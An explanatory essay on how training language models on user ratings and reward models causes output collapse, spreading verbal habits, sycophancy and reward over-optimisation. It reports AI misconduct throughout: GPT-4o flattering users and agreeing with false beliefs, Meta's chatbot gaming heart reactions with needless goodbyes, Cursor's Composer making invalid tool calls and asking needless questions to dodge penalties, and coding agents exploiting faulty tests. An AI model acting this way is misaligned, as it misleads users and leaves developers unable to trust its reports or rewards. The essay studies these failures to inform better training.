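Falahati and colleagues also ran one of the few tests on a language model. They retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, for 30 rounds on selections from its own outputs, using automatic scorers in place of users. Selecting only for helpfulness made the model less safe, and selecting only for safety made it less helpful. Using each scorer for half the selections kept both helpfulness and safety competitive. It also kept the wording more varied: about 60% of word pairs were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% with a single scorer. The experiment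 broadly supports the theory, though real users are less consistent than two fixed scorers.

Companies usually select outputs too, for instance by removing replies that break policy before looking at ratings. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) studied repeated selection by a model's owner and then by the public. In their model, if some outputs are the favourites of both, only those survive. If there are none, the owner determines which outputs can survive, and the public can only choose among those. They also prove that no such process can at once keep the outputs that only one side favours, give both sides equal influence and reach the same result from any starting point. The owner's advantage seems to depend on how the model connects the two filters. If both filters acted on the same data in every round, their effects would multiply, the order wouldn't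 matter, and a reply that both sides found acceptable could outlast either side's favourite.

### Keeping some of the original data

The most common defence against collapse is to mix in data that the latest model didn't write. Ferbach and colleagues repeated the classifier-confidence test with real photographs making up two thirds of each training set. The classes stayed roughly even, and the average score still rose before levelling off.

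Keeping the original log in the training data can also limit the decline in the grinder shop example. In the version with no replies that are both warm and right, repeated filtering lowered the share of problems solved from 64% to 20%. If the original, unfiltered log makes up half of every training set, the share stops falling at about 52%, which is still worse than not filtering at all. Wei and Zhang similarly conclude that, with malicious raters, adding real data isn't enough when the selection works against what genuine users want.

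Original data also makes the outcome less sensitive to small errors in the ratings. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the analysis to raters who disagree and make mistakes. The process still converges, but without reference data (a fixed set mixed into every round) a tiny change in the scores can produce a completely different result. In the grinder example, warm and right replies eventually become dominant because 70% of customers like them, against 60% for warm but wrong ones. If the second figure were 71%, the share of problems solved would eventually approach 20% instead of 95%. With so small a difference, though, this would take hundreds of rounds, far more than the 15 versions of Meta's social chatbot. The instability matters more in practice when the gap between ratings is large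 and the developer has misjudged which replies users rate higher.

The theory can require a lot of reference data. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee of a single stable outcome applies when reference data makes up more than $1 - 1/K$ of each training set, where $K$ is the number of outputs to choose from. With four outputs, that is more than 75%. This condition is sufficient, and Ferbach and colleagues' experiment stayed stable with less reference data than some such guarantees require.

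Users' tastes may also change as they get used to the assistant. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, extend the theory to preferences that drift towards whatever the model produces. Without reference data, an output with a large enough early lead in both the model and users' preferences takes over, and users come to prefer it. In an image experiment, planes rose from about 10% of outputs to over 95% in 20 rounds. When real photographs made up 90% of each training set, the classes stayed nearly even.

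The experiment is weak evidence that changing tastes caused the takeover. The simulated users preferred only planes from the start, and their preferences moved just 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. Fixed preferences would probably have produced almost the same result, as they did for Ferbach and colleagues. A more useful finding is that the choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to stay above 8% of outputs. An even mix of photographs did not achieve this when it made up half of the training set, but a mix weighted towards the harder-to-collect classes did when it made up one third.

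### How a verbal habit spreads

Selection also acts on trivial features of a reply. If replies that contain a certain word get a thumbs-up 55% of the time and the average is 50%, one round of filtering makes the word 10% more common. After 20 rounds, a rare word would be nearly seven times as common if the advantage stayed the same. This can happen even if users don't like the word itself, because it might appear more often in cheerful replies that they do like.

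Something similar happened to OpenAI's models, but the cause was a reward the company had designed, not user ratings. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company traced much of the increase to an optional personality called "Nerdy", which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference, but the reward used to train it also favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to be higher for outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for outputs for the same problem without them.

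The habit spread beyond that personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only to samples with them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop: rewarded outputs contain the habit, developers reuse some of those outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model produces the habit more readily. Its staff found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

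GPT-5.5 used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. That fits the feedback loop, but OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without the reused outputs, so it's unclear how much those outputs contributed beyond the direct spread during reinforcement learning. In March 2026, the company retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress mentions of goblins.

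## Why ratings favour a pleasing tone and agreement

User ratings can favour quirks that do little harm, such as a stray mention of a goblin. They can also favour a friendly tone, praise and agreement, which can change what users believe and do. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked the tone, the praise or the agreement.

### Warmth, flattery and agreement

Suppose a customer of the grinder shop writes that their grinder won't start today. They say they rinse it under the tap every day and that this is fine because the motor is sealed, but the motor isn't sealed.

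| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Warm | "How annoying, and before your first coffee too. The motor isn't sealed, so water has probably got in. Please unplug it and don't use it until we've checked it." |
| Flattering | "You clearly look after your equipment better than most people. The motor isn't sealed, though, so please unplug it until we've checked it." |
| Agreeing with a false belief | "You're right, the motor is sealed, so rinsing can't be the problem. Try another socket." |

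Only the last reply is dangerous, because it tells the customer to plug in a wet appliance. The warm reply gives the same advice a curt one would. The flattery is harmless here because the reply also corrects the customer. It would do harm if the customer had asked for an honest opinion, say on a plan to open a café, because the praise would then be the answer. Sycophancy includes false agreement and harmful flattery, but not warmth alone.

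Agreement isn't always sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as a fault only when the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A reply can also be sycophantic while disagreeing with the user's words. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts them but still tells them what they probably hoped to hear.

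The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a real example in which someone asked whether it was okay to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

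On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people then used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

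The update did well in most of OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it before release. The company launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weak check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. If users like sycophantic replies at first, those replies will score well in both training and the test.

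By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's explanation changed slightly within a few days. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The longer account of May 2 attributed the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and called this an "early assessment". OpenAI has not reported a comparison with a version trained without the new ratings reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from ratings.

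There may not even be a single answer. Suppose the total reward is

$$(1-w)\,m + w\,u$$

where $m$ is the main reward, $u$ is the reward from user ratings and $w$ is the weight on ratings. In this invented example, an honest reply scores $m = 0.8$ and $u = 0.5$, while an agreeable but wrong one scores $m = 0.6$ and $u = 0.8$. The honest reply leads by $0.2 - 0.5w$. If one change raises $w$ from 0 to 0.25, the honest reply still leads by 0.075. If a second change raises $w$ to 0.5, the honest reply falls behind by 0.05. A developer who tested either change alone would find that honesty still won, and it would make little sense to blame only one of them.

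OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, consider a trial phase for volunteers, and revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

### Whether users reward agreement

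Training models to match human choices raised this concern well before the GPT-4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two replies, and used 23 features of each pair to predict the choice. Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, though people also favoured truthful replies, other things being equal.

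Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at the same question in 2026, but separated valid claims from invalid ones. They used an automatic grader to score how agreeable each reply was in three collections of human choices. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, crowdworkers chose replies as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website compared replies, usually from two different models. Community Alignment was designed to capture diverse values and used annotators in five countries. The margins in the table show how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply.

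| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it is for agreeing with people who are right. This weakens the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to ordinary user ratings, and its voters favoured agreement most strongly in the last row, where agreement was wrong. Some of that margin could reflect other differences between the two models, such as better writing.

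Even justified agreement can bias a reward model. If most of the users' claims in a dataset are valid, the model may learn to reward agreement in general, including when the user is wrong.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested which replies people prefer and how those replies affect them. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages.

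Participants rated the replies that took their side 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and were more willing to use it again. But they became more convinced that they were right, and were 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship than people who got the critical replies. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who got the supportive replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got the critical ones.

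One of these experiments also varied tone, giving some participants warm, informal replies and others neutral ones. Tone had no significant effect on quality ratings or on how participants judged their own behaviour, so taking the user's side explains the higher ratings better than friendliness does. Tone may matter more in other settings, since Meta's chatbot changed its tone when the company trained it to get heart reactions from users.

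The live conversations probably exaggerate the preference for sycophancy. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants had presumably behaved well, so the critical chatbot was unfair to them and deserved a low rating. The imagined disputes are a better test because the critical replies followed the arguments of a human who had judged the case. People still rated those replies lower. Neither test included a reply that found some fault on both sides.

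Real ratings suggest a similar preference. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. An automatic classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. In some of these, Claude confirmed elaborate beliefs about persecution or wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word.

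Conversations with moderate or severe risks of any of these kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgment, which they often regretted. In one cluster, users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". Ratings can therefore reflect harm that users notice before they rate, but someone who now holds a false belief usually has no reason to complain.

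This evidence is observational. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more candid reply. People who want validation may also give higher ratings whatever reply they get. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in 1,000 showed severe distortion of beliefs, which was the most common severe problem.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would select such replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts to invite them, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's standard reward models to choose the best from increasingly large sets. The share of harmful replies among those chosen changed little as the sets grew. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, which may have offset users' short-term preferences, but the model still did not reliably avoid choosing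 harmful replies.

### The limits of flattery

Users don't seem to want unlimited agreement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 participants to make decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and what to forecast for the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some discussed it with one instructed to be more sycophantic, and the rest used no chatbot.

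The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't. The gap was 59 points for the more sycophantic chatbot, which participants found less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though that result was only marginally significant.

This is compatible with the results of Cheng and colleagues because they compared approval with condemnation, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. The decisions were also less personal than a quarrel with a friend, so participants had less need for reassurance. Ratings may rise with agreement up to some point and then fall. If so, training on ratings would push a blunt assistant towards more agreement and an extremely flattering one towards less, but neither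 would necessarily end up at the level of agreement that is best for the user.

Some sycophantic advice is also useful. Compared with no chatbot, the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82% of the experts surveyed had expected it to push them apart. It also made answers more accurate in tasks with a correct solution. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn from the facts in the advice and allow for a chatbot's usual bias. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, perhaps because its bias was stronger than they expected.

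### How training for warmth can reduce accuracy

Ratings could also harm accuracy indirectly, if users rate warm replies more highly and training a model to be warm makes it agree too easily. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effect of warmth training in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

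All five models became less accurate. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the test. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and it grew to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and says "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

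Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one of them. Training had not made them less capable overall.
- The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length left an increase of 7 points.
- The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Their errors changed by between a 3-point rise and a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the damage.
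- Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

It is less clear whether friendliness itself caused the errors. The experiment's definition of warm language included "validating language", which is close to agreement, so the rewritten replies may have taught the models to affirm users as well as to sound kind. Ibrahim and colleagues checked only a random sample of 50 rewritten messages and acknowledge that the warm and cold styles may differ in other ways.

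The experiment also changed tone far more than a rating filter normally would. Its models were trained only on warm replies, whereas one round of filtering in the broken grinder example raised the share of warm replies from 50% to 68%. No users rated anything in the experiment, so it can't show how much warmth their ratings would add.

A reinforcement learning experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and asked a language model to write scoring instructions for each. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an automatic judge that followed the instructions. The trained model agreed inappropriately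 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the judge favoured the opposite of each value. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the problem seems to depend on how developers define a pleasant quality.

### Warmth as part of good service

Training assistants to be cold would be a mistake. A customer with a broken grinder may reasonably want sympathy, and a reply that offers it along with the right fix serves them better than the fix alone. Warmth can also help people keep reading advice they don't like, although Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that flattery made critical information easier to accept.

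A single reply can be both warm and candid. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o write warm messages that told people they were in the wrong, and these worked about as well as neutral ones. Training a model to combine warmth and candour reliably is harder. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they say it is still an open question whether either would work.

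Some users do reward candour. The annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred less agreeable replies to invalid moral claims, and Claude users gave poor ratings to advice they had come to regret. The effect of a rating filter for a particular shop still depends on how approval and correctness vary together in its own log. If the kindest staff also avoid difficult corrections, the filter will favour both kindness and avoiding those corrections.

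### Sycophancy in models measured in 2026

In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, messages designed to draw out unjustified agreement. The models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate by 7 percentage points on average, and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. This fits OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

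More capable models were often less sycophantic. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found that the rate at which 17 models reversed their stance on a topic ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral 7B, a much smaller model. The rate was lower in models with higher overall scores from users of LMArena, a site for comparing models. But newer versions aren't always less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time.

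A single score can also be misleading. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 11 leading models to judge short moral stories and then pushed back in different ways. The table shows how much more often four of the models changed their answers with pushback than without it.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
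| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

Across ten of the models, the ranking for stated opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking for questions. A model can also be right to change its answer. Under pressure on arithmetic problems, one model redid the calculation and corrected its mistakes, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work.

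The low rates in some models show that an assistant can be widely used without being very sycophantic. None of these studies compared models by how much their developers had trained them on user ratings, so it's unclear whether ratings caused the high rates in other models.

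## What happens when a model is optimised for ratings

Reinforcement learning trains an assistant to get higher scores, often over thousands of steps, and lets it try replies that no operator ever gave. The assistant can raise its score by agreeing with users or flattering them. Companies have also seen assistants raise their scores in stranger ways, such as saying goodbye in the middle of a conversation or writing software commands that could never run.

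### Searching beyond the log

If the grinder shop's staff never wrote a reply that was both warm and right, filtering alone can't add one to the training data. Reinforcement learning might produce one, because a language model gives almost any text some probability. Among thousands of practice replies, a few will combine a friendly opening with the correct fix. If the reward model scores those replies highly, the assistant learns to write them more often and builds later variations on them.

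The same search also finds replies that score well for bad reasons. The reward model learned from replies in the log, so its scores become less trustworthy as the assistant's replies become less like those. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this shift as one of the central concerns that distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning. Training continues anyway because the formula it maximises includes the score but not its reliability.

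Even without any new replies, reinforcement learning can change the mix far more than one round of filtering. Suppose the shop's log holds three kinds of reply to a broken grinder:

- A clear fix makes up 49% of replies, works 90% of the time and gets a score of 0.7 from the reward model.
- A vague fix also makes up 49%, works 60% of the time and scores 0.5.
- A quick tip with a cheerful goodbye makes up 2%, works 40% of the time and scores 0.9.

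The shares and success rates come from an example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), while the scores and the grinder are invented. On the log, this reward model looks good. Given two random replies of different kinds, it prefers the better one 92% of the time, because goodbyes are so rare. The assistant that maximises the average score minus the penalty $\beta$ is

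$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A lower $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Average score | Share of goodbyes | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.61 | 2% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 8% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 21% | 77% |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 69% | 56% |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | Nearly 100% | 40% |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly replaces vague fixes with clear ones, but strong optimisation produces an assistant that says goodbye to nearly everyone. If the scores were chances of a thumbs-up, one round of filtering would raise the share of goodbyes only from 2% to 3%.

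### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall at OpenAI. Human judgments of every reply would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores "gold". They had this model label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised an assistant for a smaller model's score while also recording the gold score. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

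Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the assistant has moved from its starting point. (The KL divergence is the average of the log ratio in InstructGPT's penalty.) For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. Training beyond that point makes the replies worse by the gold standard. Larger reward models and more training data both improved the results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

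The penalty $\beta$ did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting point. It only kept the assistant from moving as far, much as ending training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

Such a decline in the gold score normally occurs only when the reward model's errors favour particular kinds of reply. If the errors are random, so that the model's score equals the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, replies with higher scores are still better on average, though by less than the scores suggest. For a shop, customers who click at random are therefore less of a concern than a feature of the replies, such as a cheerful goodbye, that earns clicks without solving the customer's problem.

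*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes research in which quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on which replies the errors favour. In the earlier grinder example, quality fell and then recovered with repeated filtering.

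Gao and colleagues' main experiments used no human ratings. They show how a reward model can fail to predict a person's rating, but that rating can also be a poor guide to service quality. Meta has encountered both problems.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues' study of heart reactions is one of the few public reports of reinforcement learning on real users' ratings. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with user retention. Among new users of Meta's assistant, a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using it in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

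They then collected a million examples, each containing a reply and up to ten earlier turns. Because hearts are so rare, they oversampled replies with a heart until they made up 10% of the set. They used these examples to train a reward model, built on Llama 3 8B, to predict hearts. Given one new reply with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the assistant not optimised for hearts, the reward model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. However, it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

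Like OpenAI with GPT-4o, Meta mixed the user signal with other rewards. Two more reward models, trained on expert annotators' judgments, scored helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 70B assistant that differed only in the weight on hearts. They assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

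| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

A million replies received roughly 1,000 hearts at a weight of 0, 1,097 at 0.1 and 1,280 at 0.3. The 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 19% for the smaller increase and 19% to 37% for the larger. The real uncertainty is greater, because these intervals assume that every prompt is independent, and one user may send many prompts. The smaller increase could therefore be due to chance, but the larger one probably isn't.

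The assistant learned to say goodbye too often because users often give a heart as they leave. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. After training, the assistant answered one greeting with "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." At a weight of 0.3, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

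Goodbyes can't explain most of the extra hearts, though. If a reply with "bye" gets hearts at twice the usual rate, raising the share of such replies by about 2 percentage points adds only about 2% more hearts, and the total increase was 28%. The rest probably came mainly from tone. Han and colleagues found the replies more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Someone who wants company may really prefer a cheerful assistant, so not all of the increase comes from gaming the ratings.

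The reward model was fairly accurate. Its average predictions rose by 18% and 33%, both within the confidence intervals for the live results. The main weakness was that hearts are a poor guide to whether a reply helped. Helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts grew. Han and colleagues put the falls at 4% and 16%, but these percentages depend on the scale's arbitrary zero point. Adding 10 to every helpfulness score would shrink the larger fall to about 2% without changing any rankings.

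It's also doubtful that the extra hearts would keep many users. A 28% increase in hearts from a base of 0.1% is 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the link Han and colleagues found would imply about 0.02% higher odds of a user returning in the second week. They report no retention figures from the live test. They suggest optimising for hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high, but leave this for future work.

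### Version 12 of Meta's social chatbot

The reward model for Meta's social chatbots became unreliable. In seven-day tests, Nie and colleagues compared each new chatbot version with the one in use, measuring how regularly people engaged with the chatbots and how much active users engaged. Version 11 raised regular engagement by 4.5% and the amount of engagement among active users by 18.2%. Version 12 raised regular engagement by just 0.05% and lowered the amount by 2.9%.

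Version 12 had looked like a great success by the reward model's scores. Before each release, the team calculates a win rate, which is how often the reward model scores the new version's reply above the old version's for the same prompt. On users' conversations, successful versions had typically won 50% to 65% of the time, and version 12 won 70.7%. But on internal conversations, held by people such as contractors and Meta's researchers, it won only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of replies that the reward model couldn't score accurately.

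The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning sign, along with any large gap between the two kinds of conversation. Engagement rose again in versions 13 to 15. The limit works like the penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments, by stopping the optimisation sooner. There is little evidence for the exact number, only one clear failure in eight public releases. The team also changed its annotation guidelines and training data after version 12 to reduce a surge in emojis, so the limit may be only part of the reason for the recovery.

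Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to November 2024 matched annotators' choices 63% of the time on that month's live conversations, but only 55% on the December batch, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the December data to its training raised this to 67%. A company that keeps changing its chatbot therefore has to keep retraining the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which such retraining slowed over-optimisation, though each round helped less than the one before.

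### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, updates its model much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' behaviour. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and runs a set of tests. If the tests show no serious decline, it releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so almost all the training data comes from the version being trained, which reduces the risk of learning from outdated behaviour.

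Composer learned to exploit two gaps in the rewards. One involved its tool calls, such as those for reading files or running programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. If success earns +1 and failure −1, and Composer succeeds at a hard task 20% of the time, a real attempt averages $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, while an invalid call in effect earns 0. Training made real attempts at hard tasks less likely but didn't discourage invalid calls, so Composer began to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples, so that in this case they would earn −1, less than the average for a real attempt.

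The other gap let Composer avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question, because part of the reward depended on the code it changed. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never favoured editing over asking, even when Composer had already asked enough. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward function, though the company doesn't say how.

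Thumbs-up ratings at Meta discouraged clarifying questions. Whether a model asks too many questions or too few depends on what the developer measures. *Better Call Reward* (2026) found a similar pattern in models trained on legal reasoning. It proves that when a reward depends only on surface features and there is no penalty for failing to commit to an answer, the best strategy is never to commit. In its experiment, the surface features improved while accuracy fell.

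Cursor reports that real-time training improved Composer 1.5 in live comparisons. Edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The company gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Edit survival could also rise if Composer asked questions instead of making risky edits, a behaviour that Cursor had to correct. Suppose that 80 easy edits survive 90% of the time and 20 risky ones survive 40% of the time, or 80% overall. If Composer replaces half the risky edits with questions, the survival rate of the remaining edits rises to 84%, even though Composer has done less work. The fall in dissatisfied messages is harder to explain this way, because users who wanted an edit would probably complain about needless questions.

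Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but people who need working code will object. Each hack then becomes "a bug report" that helps the company improve its training. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

That last claim is true but assumes the point in dispute. The argument is stronger for faults that users can see. A user whose code doesn't run will complain within minutes, and a five-hour cycle lets Cursor respond quickly. But a user may not notice a security hole, and Cursor will then reward the edit as a success. Cursor's own examples are mixed evidence. Users' reactions didn't prevent either hack, because the faults lay in how Cursor turned those reactions into rewards. The company found the excess of questions by tracking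 how often Composer edited code.

Still, treating hacks as bug reports can work well if someone detects them. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents on tasks with faulty automatic tests and repaired each test after an agent exploited it. They left the reward for the original exploit in place so that agents had no incentive to hide exploits. Across 20 controlled training runs, this cut reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%. The share of new problems that agents solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. However, developers can't repair a user's inability to spot a security hole the way they can repair a faulty test.

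### Simulated users who reward harm

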